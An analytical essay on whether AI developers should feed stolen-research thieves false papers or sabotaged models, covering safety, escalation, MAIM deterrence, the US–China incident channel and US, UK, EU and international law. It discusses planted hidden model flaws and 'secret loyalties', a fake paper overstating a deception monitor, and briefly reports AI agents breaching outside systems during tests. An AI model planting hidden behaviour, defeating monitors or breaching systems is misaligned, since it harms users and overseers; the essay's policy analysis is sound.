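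A defender of the operation could blame the thief for selling a stolen model without adequate tests, which might matter to a court but would not protect the patients. A better defence is that the developer could choose a flaw that affects only AI research, such as a tendency to design misleading training experiments. The Fool's Gold models offer some support for this, since their scores in ordinary maths barely fell. But nobody has shown that a model trained to reason badly about experiments in one field would still reason well about clinical trials.

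The Farewell operation is weak evidence either way, because no public record shows that the defective plans Weiss described hurt anyone. But if his account is right, the planners were willing to let sabotaged designs into civilian chemical plants that handled dangerous materials.

### Harm to safety

False safety research could endanger people in the deceiver's own country. Suppose a planted paper reports that a cheap monitoring program catches 99 per cent of a model's attempts to deceive its operators, when in fact it misses most of them. The rival adopts the program, drops a slower check and gives its next model access to the internet, through which the model could reach computers in the deceiver's country.

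The incidents of 2026 showed that a developer's mistakes can harm outsiders. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Nobody is known to have fed OpenAI false safety research, but a laboratory that relied on such research would be more likely to have accidents, and its models might be more capable than those involved in 2026. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that if a state lost control of a far more powerful system, even that state's allies would be in danger.

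A lie about safety could also go undetected longer than a lie about efficiency. A false training recipe eventually produces a disappointing model, which engineers can see. But a worthless monitoring program may appear to work for months, because a log with no alerts could mean either that the model is behaving well or that the program is missing its bad behavior.

Hidden defects also make misbehaviour harder to diagnose. When a model misbehaves, engineers have to decide whether the cause is an ordinary bug, a dangerous tendency that arose in training, or something an enemy planted. If they fix the wrong thing, the danger remains. IAPS says that methods for protecting models against planted behaviour, including audits of the finished model, are still significantly underdeveloped. A laboratory that had once found foreign sabotage might also be too quick to blame it again and dismiss good evidence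 that its own training methods were producing dangerous models.

A rule against falsifying safety research would reduce these risks, but it is unclear which research the rule should cover, since a false claim about training can also make the finished model less predictable. A rival that found any lies in the archive might also discard the genuine safety papers.

Chinese officials already distrusted American warnings. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes talks in Switzerland in 2024 at which the Chinese delegation dismissed concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". If they discovered a planted safety paper, they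 would have a good reason for that suspicion.

A serious counterargument is that slowing a reckless rival may make everyone safer, and a training run that fails in the laboratory leaves no dangerous model to release. This argument supports false research that makes a run fail early and visibly, but not a lie about safety or a flaw designed to stay hidden until people depend on the system.

### Racing on false signals

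A rival also reads stolen research to judge how far ahead the developer is. A false training method has to look like an advance to tempt the rival, so a false report of a 20 per cent saving in computing also makes the developer look more efficient than it is. The rival may then buy more chips or cut short its safety tests to catch up.

In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) say that states could be driven into an all-out race towards artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. They would race because each believes that whoever gets there first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A false report can strengthen that belief as well as a true one can.

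The former Reagan officials who described faked missile-defence results counted the extra Soviet spending as a success. The same trick could backfire in AI, because a rival that responds by buying chips and hiring researchers still has them after it discovers the lie.

False signs of progress might even provoke an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, describes a government that has uncertain evidence of a rival's breakthrough and must either wait for better information or attack. Let *q* be the chance that the breakthrough is real, *C* the cost of a needless attack and *L* the cost of failing to stop a real breakthrough. If a justified attack would succeed, attacking has the lower expected cost when

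*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *C*, or *q* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If missing a real breakthrough would be nine times as bad as a needless attack, the threshold for attacking is a 10 per cent chance that the breakthrough is real. A stolen file that raised officials' estimate of that chance from 5 to 15 per cent would then change their decision. The essay suggests that states may see missing a breakthrough as an existential threat, which would lower the threshold further. The formula leaves out the danger that even a justified attack could start a war, so governments should be more cautious than it implies.

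A developer could instead plant reports of failure to make itself look less advanced. That might calm a rival for a while, but a strong new model would then come as a greater shock. DeepSeek's R1 surprised financial markets and senior American officials in January 2025 without any known deception, according to the AI Frontiers essay. The essay also argues that false reports of slow progress would be destabilising, especially if the other side recognised them as false.

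These fears are easy to exaggerate. The United States and China are already competing hard, and each can compare stolen papers with the other's chip purchases, hiring and products. One folder of false papers is unlikely to change a national budget. Leitenberg's interviews also suggest that false reports about American germ weapons did not decide Soviet policy, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. The risk is greater when the lies continue for months through a source that the rival's intelligence service considers its best.

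### Escalation

If the rival's engineers trace a failed training run to a planted file, they will know the harm was deliberate, but they may not know whether the developer acted alone or how much else it doctored. The developer may consider the operation self-defence inside its own network, since the file did nothing until someone stole it. The rival's government is more likely to consider the damage in its own laboratory an attack.

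China could retaliate in several ways. Just Security, discussing possible American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, says that Beijing's most consequential response would be to restrict exports of critical minerals. The United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths and only a small buffer against a long restriction. Beijing could restrict the same exports in response to sabotage, or plant doctored material of its own.

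An unrelated accident could then make matters worse. Suppose that a month after the rival finds the false research, a fire destroys part of its main data centre. Investigators would readily suspect the developer and would give its denial little weight, because the earlier operation had depended on lying. The story of the Siberian pipeline shows how easily people can connect an accident with sabotage. If Soviet leaders had blamed the CIA instead of the builders for the 1982 fire near Tobolsk, a construction fault might have caused an international crisis.

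#### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists think fear of sabotage could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, could dominate all the others, so rivals would disable its project before it succeeded. A government that expected this would have less reason to attempt such a project.

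They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The possible attacks escalate from covert interference with training runs to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. To lower the risk of war, the three propose that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, agree on inspections and build data centres away from cities. Their main example of a project worth stopping is fully automated AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors without people.

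Critics doubt that sabotage would stop a determined government. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues objected that a state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it has little reason to give in. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of advanced AI, argues that sabotage would mostly cause delay. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to a copy saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

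MIRI also points out that automation of AI research is likely to advance gradually, so a state could approach the forbidden point in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Inspectors could help, but *Superintelligence Strategy* relies partly on the threat of sabotage to get states to accept inspections, and that threat is hard to make before anyone can tell whether a state has passed the forbidden point.

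Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the main dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They think automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger, as American threats to answer a devastating cyberattack have done, and that deterrence does not require proof of who carried out the sabotage.

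Whichever side is right, the argument does little to justify secretly feeding a rival false research. A threat can deter only people who know about it, so a deception that must stay secret can't work as a deterrent. False research also misleads any thief who uses it, including one that is years from superintelligence and only trying to catch up. If nobody can prove who was responsible for sabotage, the threat may still deter, but a government whose data centre has been damaged has more freedom to choose whom to blame.

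Deception also makes it harder for states to judge each other's progress, which MAIM requires them to do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, says that countries would need high visibility into AI infrastructure in a world that relied on threats of sabotage. A company might discourage theft by openly announcing that some of its files were false. This warning would protect the company's research, but a rival would not learn from it which AI projects to avoid.

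Some evidence suggests that states might tolerate covert sabotage. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises, teams playing the United States and China have often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly, and MIRI describes the result as stable. MIRI admits that the sample is limited. Players, unlike governments, also do not have to answer to a frightened public after a real accident.

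Two of Rehman's co-authors, Michael Mazarr and Karl Mueller, have suggested ways to avoid the contest. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller also emphasise resilience. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack early, and it gains that security without deceiving anyone.

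### The US–China incident channel

A government that suspects sabotage needs a quick way to ask about it. On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a nearly identical statement that China's State Council made the next day, except that it said "AI" where the White House used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

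By 20 November there was no public sign that the channel was working. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still describing an agreement to establish it, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules. New American restrictions on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal were also straining the relationship, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*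 (2026).

The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be one likely trigger. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, divided incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI.

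A sabotaged model would confuse those categories. Suppose a Chinese system built on such a model starts disrupting a power network, and Beijing sends an alert because it thinks an accident is under way. American officials who know about the sabotage would have to either admit it or lie through a channel meant to prevent misunderstandings. Officials who don't know about it might pass on false assurances in good faith.

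The alert would also be valuable intelligence. Weiss and the CIA had no reliable way to learn whether their altered goods had worked, but a modern deceiver could find out from a Chinese incident report. Once Beijing discovered such an operation, it would have a strong reason not to report its own failures. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A government is unlikely to share such information with someone who may be using it to improve a deception.

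China would also have reason to doubt American warnings. A message that a certain training method was producing dangerous behaviour would look much like the false reports of failure that a deceiver might plant. Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. If Chinese engineers thought the American advice might be false, they would have to repeat every test themselves, and in an emergency they might not have time.

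Exposure would not necessarily end the channel. Governments spy on each other while they negotiate, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite a row over an alleged Chinese spy linked to the chipmaker Nvidia. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes both leaders as upbeat. The two sides might need the channel most just after one had discovered sabotage. But it would have a better chance of surviving if it already had staff, rules and a record of truthful alerts. As of November 2026, it was not publicly known to have any of these.

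### Harm to the developer

Customers who learned that a developer had built a sabotaged model would want to know whether theirs was safe, and few hospitals or ministries could check for themselves. The developer could say that it had altered only a decoy, but customers would have to trust a company that had just admitted to an elaborate deception. It could also invite outside auditors, but they would have to rely on the same immature detection methods as the rival.

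Governments might be especially worried. IAPS says more than 60 per cent of US federal employees use AI every day, and that agencies are bringing it into intelligence analysis and military operations. An allied government that uses an American model has to consider whether the model's developer or the US government might one day treat it as a target. Chinese companies could use the scandal to sell their own models to those governments. No study has measured how much business a developer would lose, so any estimate is a guess.

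Customers would probably object much less to ordinary decoys. Companies openly sell honeypots, and OpenAI has said publicly that it is adding deceptive tripwires to its research systems. A fake password on an internal server gives a hospital no reason to doubt the answers it gets from a model. Customers would be more likely to lose trust in a developer that shows it can hide a flaw in the kind of product it sells.

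The staff who create that flaw could become a danger. To hide the decoy from colleagues who might talk, managers may let a small team alter weights without the usual review and keep its work out of the normal logs. If a foreign service recruits a team member, or one bears a grudge, that person knows how to plant hidden behaviour and perhaps has a way to put it into a real model. IAPS recommends strict access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes to detect insider threats, but a secret operation creates pressure to make exceptions to all of these.

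The worst result IAPS describes is a secret loyalty, in which a model works towards an attacker's goals in many situations without needing a trigger. IAPS says current models lack the abilities this would take but may acquire them soon. A team that had practised hiding a simple fault would not automatically know how to build a secret loyalty, but it would have learned which inspections its own company's models could pass.

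Researchers already train models with hidden behaviour to study how to detect it, and they publish the methods, so people who don't work on deception can learn them too. The added danger comes from giving someone secret permission to use them. A developer could limit that danger by building the decoy on computers with no connection to its real models, requiring two people to approve each change and giving a full record to someone outside the team. But each precaution increases the number of people who could reveal the operation.

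### Which deceptions are most dangerous?

| Deception | Who could be hurt | Likely reaction to discovery | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty server or file that raises an alarm | Almost nobody | The intruder hides or leaves | Yes, by deleting it |
| False research about efficiency | The rival, and the developer's own staff if they find it | Distrust of other stolen files; possible retaliation | Only by admitting the lie |
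| False safety research | Anyone within reach of the rival's systems | Distrust of genuine warnings | Only by admitting the lie, perhaps too late |
| Sabotaged model | Users of every product built on it, and people who depend on them | The rival's government may treat it as an attack | No, once others have copied it |

This order is a judgement, since nobody has compared the harms in an experiment. It depends largely on how many people can notice the falsehood before it hurts someone. A false training method passes through researchers who decide whether to test it, engineers who build it and managers who pay for the full run, but a sabotaged model can produce its fault automatically for a user who doesn't know there is anything to check.

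A sabotaged model is also the most likely to help the thief. If the rival finds the flaw and removes it, it has a working model, much as critics of Merlin feared that Iran would keep the useful parts of the bomb drawings. If the rival misses the flaw, bystanders are in danger. The sabotage works as intended only if the flaw stays hidden through testing and then appears inside the rival's laboratory before any customer uses the model, and the developer has little control over that timing.

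The details of an operation can raise or lower its place in the table. False efficiency research is more dangerous if it encourages the rival to skip a safety check, and less dangerous if it concerns a method that fails visibly in a small experiment. Even an empty server can do some harm if the developer names it carelessly. An intruder who saw a server named after a model two generations ahead of anything on sale might report a breakthrough to its government without getting inside.

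## Who may lawfully run such an operation?

A company in the United States may put decoys on its own computers, but it may not break into or damage a thief's computers, even to recover its own files. Knowingly passing doctored technology to a foreign state is harder to classify, because no US statute deals with it directly. Its legality depends on what the company releases, what harm follows and who authorised the release.

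| Act | US company acting alone | US government | UK and EU companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing decoys on one's own systems | Generally lawful | Lawful | Generally lawful, with data-protection duties |
| Planting code that acts on the thief's systems | A crime if it gains access or does damage | Lawful with proper authority | A crime without official authority |
| Passing doctored technology to a foreign state | Unsettled, with risks under export, fraud and injury law | Counterintelligence or covert action, depending on the purpose | Unsettled, and governed mostly by national law |

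### What a company may do on its own

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation and take information from it, or to intentionally damage it by sending code. The Act covers computers abroad if their use affects US commerce or communications, and it has no exception for victims who hack back. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, maximum penalties range from one year in prison for simple trespass to life in prison when intentional damage causes a death. Victims can also sue.

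A company's decoys do not normally break this law, because the company controls the machines they are on. Recording the intruder can also involve the Wiretap Act, which restricts intercepting communications. Its exceptions allow a company to monitor its network to protect its property, and allow investigators to intercept a trespasser's communications with the owner's permission. In Britain and the EU, data-protection law covers logs that identify a person, and network security is a legitimate reason for keeping them.

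A decoy file that fetches a tiny image from the defender's server is close to the legal boundary. The thief's software requests the image, so the defender can argue that they never entered the thief's computer. That argument fails if the file runs a program that searches the thief's disk. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is at least as strict, since it covers anyone who makes a computer perform a function in order to gain access they know is unauthorised.

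The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives decoys some further legal support. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, lists network monitoring and defensive measures among the activities the Act authorises. A defensive measure detects, prevents or mitigates a cyber threat. The company must apply it to its own systems or to those of someone who has agreed. The definition excludes measures that destroy, substantially harm or give unauthorised access to anyone else's system or data.

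A false research paper might therefore qualify, if the company could show that the paper mitigated the theft, but a model built to wreck the thief's servers would not. The Act also shields companies from lawsuits over monitoring and sharing information, but not over operating defensive measures. A company that misjudges a defensive measure can therefore be sued, though it can cite the Act's permission in its defense.

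The Act could lapse before a deception ends. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports two brief lapses. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* gives the current expiry date as 11 December 2026. The House's annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035, but in July the Senate voted against starting debate on its own version of the bill. A lapse would not make decoys illegal, but a company mid-operation would have to rely on older, narrower exceptions to monitor the intruder.

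#### The failed hack-back bills

Tom Graves, a Republican congressman from Georgia, introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty bill in 2017 and again in 2019. It would have exempted tracking code that a thief carried off with stolen files, provided the code did not destroy data or open a back door. It would also have given victims a defence against prosecution for entering an attacker's computer to identify or watch the attacker or to disrupt the attack. They would have had to notify the FBI first, and people whose computers they entered could still have sued them.

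Supporters argued that the police could not pursue every hacker and that victims needed to know what they could legally do. Opponents pointed out that attackers often work through other people's machines, so a victim who struck back might damage a hospital server that the attacker had taken over. Neither bill got out of committee.

Even these bills would not have legalised a destructive model, because they excluded intentionally destroying information on someone else's computer. They did not mention false research.

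### Doctored technology and feed material

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a company that leaves a doctored file for a thief could argue that it neither transmitted the file nor accessed the thief's computer, because the thief did the copying. A prosecutor could reply that anyone who puts a file where a known thief will take it has caused its transmission. The Act defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. False research that makes a training run fail would probably not meet that definition, because it wastes the rival's money but leaves its computers intact. A model that deletes files would meet it, but it is less clear whether a model that writes faulty code for its users would.

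American prosecutors have little reason to bring such a case on behalf of a foreign intelligence service. A hospital harmed by the doctored model would be more likely to sue. The Act bars suits over negligently designed software, but the flaw in a doctored model is deliberate. State injury law might also apply, and the company's own planning documents would show that it knew about the flaw.

American firms reportedly helped the CIA sell doctored products in the Farewell operation. Without government backing, a company that did this could be committing fraud, because it would be taking the buyer's money under false pretences. A fraud charge would be much harder to bring against a company that left a false file for a burglar, because it would take no payment.

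#### Export controls

Feed material creates a different risk because it is true. US export rules cover technology and software as well as goods, and sending a controlled design abroad electronically can require a licence. A company has not exported anything when it suffers an ordinary theft, but officials could treat it as a knowing release if the company deliberately leaves controlled technology for an intruder it believes works for a foreign military. The regulations do not directly address this situation, but wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

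A deliberately flawed chip design may still contain technology subject to export controls. The rules for AI models have also been unstable. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the unpublished weights of the largest models, but in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A company would need to check the rules on the day of release, and again if it continued the operation.

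Published information is generally exempt, so the safest feed material is research that the company has published or is about to publish. The company also risks losing trade secret protection for anything more valuable it gives away, because American law requires the owner of a trade secret to take reasonable measures to keep it secret. If a former employee later took the same information to a competitor, the competitor could argue that the company had already given it to a foreign government.

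### Liability for letting the intruder stay

NIST's warning about delayed containment reflects a principle of negligence law, under which people can be liable for foreseeable harm they failed to take reasonable care to prevent. Suppose the intruder uses the invented developer's servers to attack a customer in the third week. The customer would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and that prompt eviction would have prevented the attack. The developer's logs would help, because they would show that its staff had watched the intruder and chosen not to evict it.

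The developer could defend itself by citing CISA's support for a delay in removing the intruder, but only until it has found every route the intruder has into its systems. After that, it is letting the intruder stay for the sake of the deception, which does not benefit the injured customer.

A developer has less time to run such an operation if the intruder has reached personal data. Every US state requires companies to notify people whose personal information has been stolen, although many allow a delay at the request of law enforcement. In the EU and UK, a company normally has 72 hours to tell the data-protection regulator about a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Contracts with customers may set shorter deadlines. A developer that wanted to let an intruder stay would therefore first have to move the intruder away from customer data.

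### What the government may do

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act explicitly excludes lawfully authorised work by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies, according to a manual for prosecutors from the US Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section. Officials still need authority from another source, which depends on the operation's purpose.

The FBI leads counterintelligence inside the United States. By law the CIA has no police or internal-security role there, so a case that began on an American developer's network would normally go to the FBI. Its agents could watch the intruder, run a double agent or supply false documents, as they did with Joseph Cassidy. No US statute creates a body like Britain's Twenty Committee to decide which of a private company's secrets an operation may release, so the FBI and the company would have to decide that themselves.

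An operation meant to damage a foreign AI programme may need the president's approval. US law defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must sign a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign-policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the president can decide first, but must put the finding in writing within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve past actions or authorise a breach of the Constitution or a federal statute.

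The president must normally report a finding to the intelligence committees of Congress before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit this notice to eight members of Congress: the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two committees. If the president gives no advance notice, he or she must inform the committees in a timely fashion and explain why notice was not given earlier. Presidents and Congress have long disagreed about how much delay "timely" permits.

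The definition excludes "traditional counterintelligence activities". Feeding a discovered spy a few false files to learn what the spy's employer wants is traditional counterintelligence by almost any reading. Spending a year trying to ruin a rival country's next AI model looks much more like an attempt to change economic or military conditions abroad. An agency that wants to avoid a finding has an incentive to call that counterintelligence too. Courts rarely review such decisions, so the government's own lawyers and the congressional committees would usually decide whether the exclusion applies.

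US law also forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policy or media. The rule concerns intent, so false research planted for a foreign laboratory would not break it merely because an American newspaper later repeated the research. But planners who expected the falsehood to reach American regulators would have difficulty defending the operation under this rule.

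Under section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, a British minister can authorise acts abroad by the foreign-intelligence services. Anyone who carries out an authorised act is not liable for it in the UK, and the Act's wording may be broad enough to cover a company's staff. In the EU, each member state remains responsible for its own national security, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for that purpose.

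### What a company could do at the government's request

A company could leave the stolen account open while the FBI watched, place decoys, or have its researchers check that a false paper would convince an expert. Most of this is lawful for the company even without the government. The government's role matters more when the company would release controlled technology or hand over a doctored model, because officials can license an export or bring the work within an authorised operation.

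An informal request gives the company much less protection than it might expect. The exclusion in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers the activities of agencies and doesn't mention companies. A company working under an agency's close direction could argue that its work was the agency's activity, but it would want that direction in writing. A defendant who relied on an official's approval generally has to show that the official had the power to give it, and an informal request from an FBI agent cannot waive a statute.

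Government contractors have somewhat firmer protection. American courts have held that a contractor is not liable for properly carrying out valid government instructions, but loses this immunity if it exceeds them. In some contracts, an agency can also agree to cover losses from unusually dangerous work. If someone sues, the state secrets privilege can keep evidence out of court and even end the case, but only the government can invoke it.

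A finding for covert action must also state whether any outside party that is not a government contractor or otherwise subject to government rules will take a significant part. A company might therefore ask whether a finding exists and how it describes the company's role, although officials might refuse to tell anyone without a security clearance.

Such protection can be uncertain. American telephone companies that helped the National Security Agency with warrantless surveillance after the attacks of September 2001 faced dozens of lawsuits until Congress granted them immunity in 2008. An AI developer could not count on Congress to do the same, and American immunity would not protect its staff from prosecution in another country.

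### Duties that limit secrecy

A developer may have to report an intrusion while it is still deceiving the intruder. The main reporting rules cover different things, and most of the AI-specific ones would not apply to the theft of 600 research documents.

| Rule | Date of effect | Stolen research | Stolen weights | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule, for public companies | December 2023 for most companies | Covered if material to investors | Covered if material to investors | Four business days after finding it material |
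| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Not named | Covered if death or bodily injury results | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Not named | Covered if death or bodily injury results | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Not named | Not named; covered if serious harm follows | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Published July 2025; voluntary | Not named | Covered | Five days |

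#### Investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which roughly means important to a reasonable investor. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay, so they can't postpone it to keep a deception going. They don't have to disclose technical details that would hinder their response. The rule covers Alphabet and Meta but not privately owned developers.

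The attorney general can delay disclosure for up to 30 days by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and can then add another 30 days. In extraordinary circumstances, a final national-security extension can add 60 more, for a total of 120 days. Any further delay would require an exemption from the SEC. Justice Department guidelines allow for cases in which disclosure would expose a confidential source or a planned operation against the hackers. The invented developer's two months of feeding would fit within these limits, but an operation as long as Cassidy's would not, unless the intrusion never became material.

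#### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier developers, which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a report when someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation and this "results in death or bodily injury". A spy who copied the weights but hurt nobody would not trigger that duty. The law separately covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as an incident that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

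The amended RAISE Act uses the same test, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. An earlier version would have covered any theft of weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording could have applied to a theft by a hostile state before anyone was injured. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amendment as an effort to match California's law.

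Both laws also set a 24-hour deadline if a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But under the weight-theft test, a theft that has injured nobody is not yet a critical safety incident, so the deadline, read literally, would rarely apply to pure espionage.

The laws may also restrict a deception through the developer's own safety framework. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights. If a developer promised in its framework to remove intruders promptly, leaving one in place could break the law even when the theft was not reportable. In New York, the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

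Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, and neither expressly limits the ban to statements to the public. A planted paper reporting that a dangerous model was safe might therefore violate the ban, and an exception for good-faith statements would be hard to invoke for a deliberate lie. The developer could argue that a file shown only to a thief is not a "statement" as legislators meant the word.

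The definition of "deploy" could cause a similar problem. It includes making a frontier model available to a third party for copying, and a developer must publish a report on a new model before or when deploying it. Read literally, the definition could cover a doctored frontier model left for a spy to copy. Legislators were surely thinking of customers, and a court might reject that reading, but the developer would be relying on an untested argument.

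Both laws let developers redact published documents to protect cybersecurity or national security. Developers must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, though officials can pass them to other agencies. An incident report would therefore not make a deception public, but more people would know about it.

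#### Europe

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to secure them and to report serious incidents without undue delay. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not mention stolen weights. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the rules for these models.

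The European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice goes further. Developers who sign its *Safety & Security Chapter* agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's involvement. Such breaches expressly include the exfiltration of weights, which the Code defines as either unauthorised access to weights or "associated assets" in secure storage, or their removal. A spy who reached the storage system without copying anything could therefore trigger a report. Whether research documents count as associated assets is unclear.

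Signatories to the Code must update the Commission's AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, so reporting would continue for as long as the deception did. Their first report must describe what they have done or intend to do in response, so a developer feeding false files to the intruder would have to disclose that plan or omit something the Code requires. The Code allows for missed deadlines in "exceptional circumstances", but has no procedure like the American attorney general's delay. A developer can avoid these commitments by not signing, but must then show another way that it complies with the AI Act. The UK has no comparable reporting law for frontier developers.

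### International law

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions expressly permits ruses of war, including decoys and misinformation. But it forbids perfidy, which includes killing or injuring an enemy by pretending to have protected status, such as that of a wounded soldier. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts that ruses are lawful. These rules apply only in armed conflict, so they do not settle what one country may do to another's AI laboratory in peacetime.

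No general treaty bans giving a spy false information in peacetime, and governments have long done it. Cases are harder when the false information causes damage. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force, which can include sabotage that kills people or destroys property on a large enough scale. The *Tallinn Manual*, an unofficial guide to international law in cyberspace, reports that some of its experts thought the damage Stuxnet did was serious enough to count as an armed attack. A failed training run falls far short of that, but a doctored model that shut down a power network could come much closer.

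The rule against intervention forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, as the International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986. Lawyers dispute whether deception can be coercion. On a narrow view it can't, because the victim still makes its own choices, however badly informed. On a broader view, a state coerces another by secretly taking away the other's control over its own policy. A few false papers probably wouldn't count as coercion on either view, but a campaign that crippled a national AI programme might on the broader one.

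Governments also disagree about whether sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. France says it is. The UK says current international law contains no such specific rule for cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention. The same doctored model could therefore be unlawful in France's view but lawful in the UK's.

A government accused of sabotage might claim that its act was a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act permitted in response to another state's wrong. But many lawyers think that international law does not generally prohibit espionage. If they are right, stealing research may not be a wrong that permits a countermeasure. President Obama and President Xi agreed in 2015 that neither country would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage, but this was a political promise and not a treaty. A countermeasure must also be proportionate and aim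 to make the other state stop, and a flaw kept secret from that state can hardly serve this aim.

The accused government could also argue that the victim harmed itself by stealing the model and choosing to use it. International law has no clear rule on that argument, which would be weaker if people in a third country were hurt. Acting through a company would not remove the government's responsibility, since a state is responsible for private conduct that it instructs, directs or controls.

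## When would feeding a rival beat evicting it?

Leaving an intruder in the network to mislead it is worthwhile only if doing so helps the developer more than immediate eviction would. The developer can compare the two options in months of lead over the rival. A false result that delays the rival by four months adds four months to the lead, while a stolen method that the rival would have needed two months to discover subtracts two.

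### A comparison in months

The value of feeding the intruder is

*p*(*D* + *I*) − (1 − *p*)*B* − *L* − *R*.

Here *p* is the chance that the rival believes the false material. If it does, the rival loses *D* months and the developer gains intelligence worth *I*, such as knowledge of what the rival is working on. If it doesn't, the developer suffers *B*, the harm from being found out. In either case the developer gives up feed material worth *L* and suffers other harms, *R*.

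Suppose that *D* is 4 months, *I* is 1, *B* is 2, *L* is 2 and *R* is 0.5, and that evicting the intruder today is worth 1 month because it stops further theft. These figures and all later variations on them are invented. Feeding is then worth 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) − 2.5, or 7*p* − 4.5. It beats eviction only if *p* is above 5.5 ÷ 7, or about 79 per cent.

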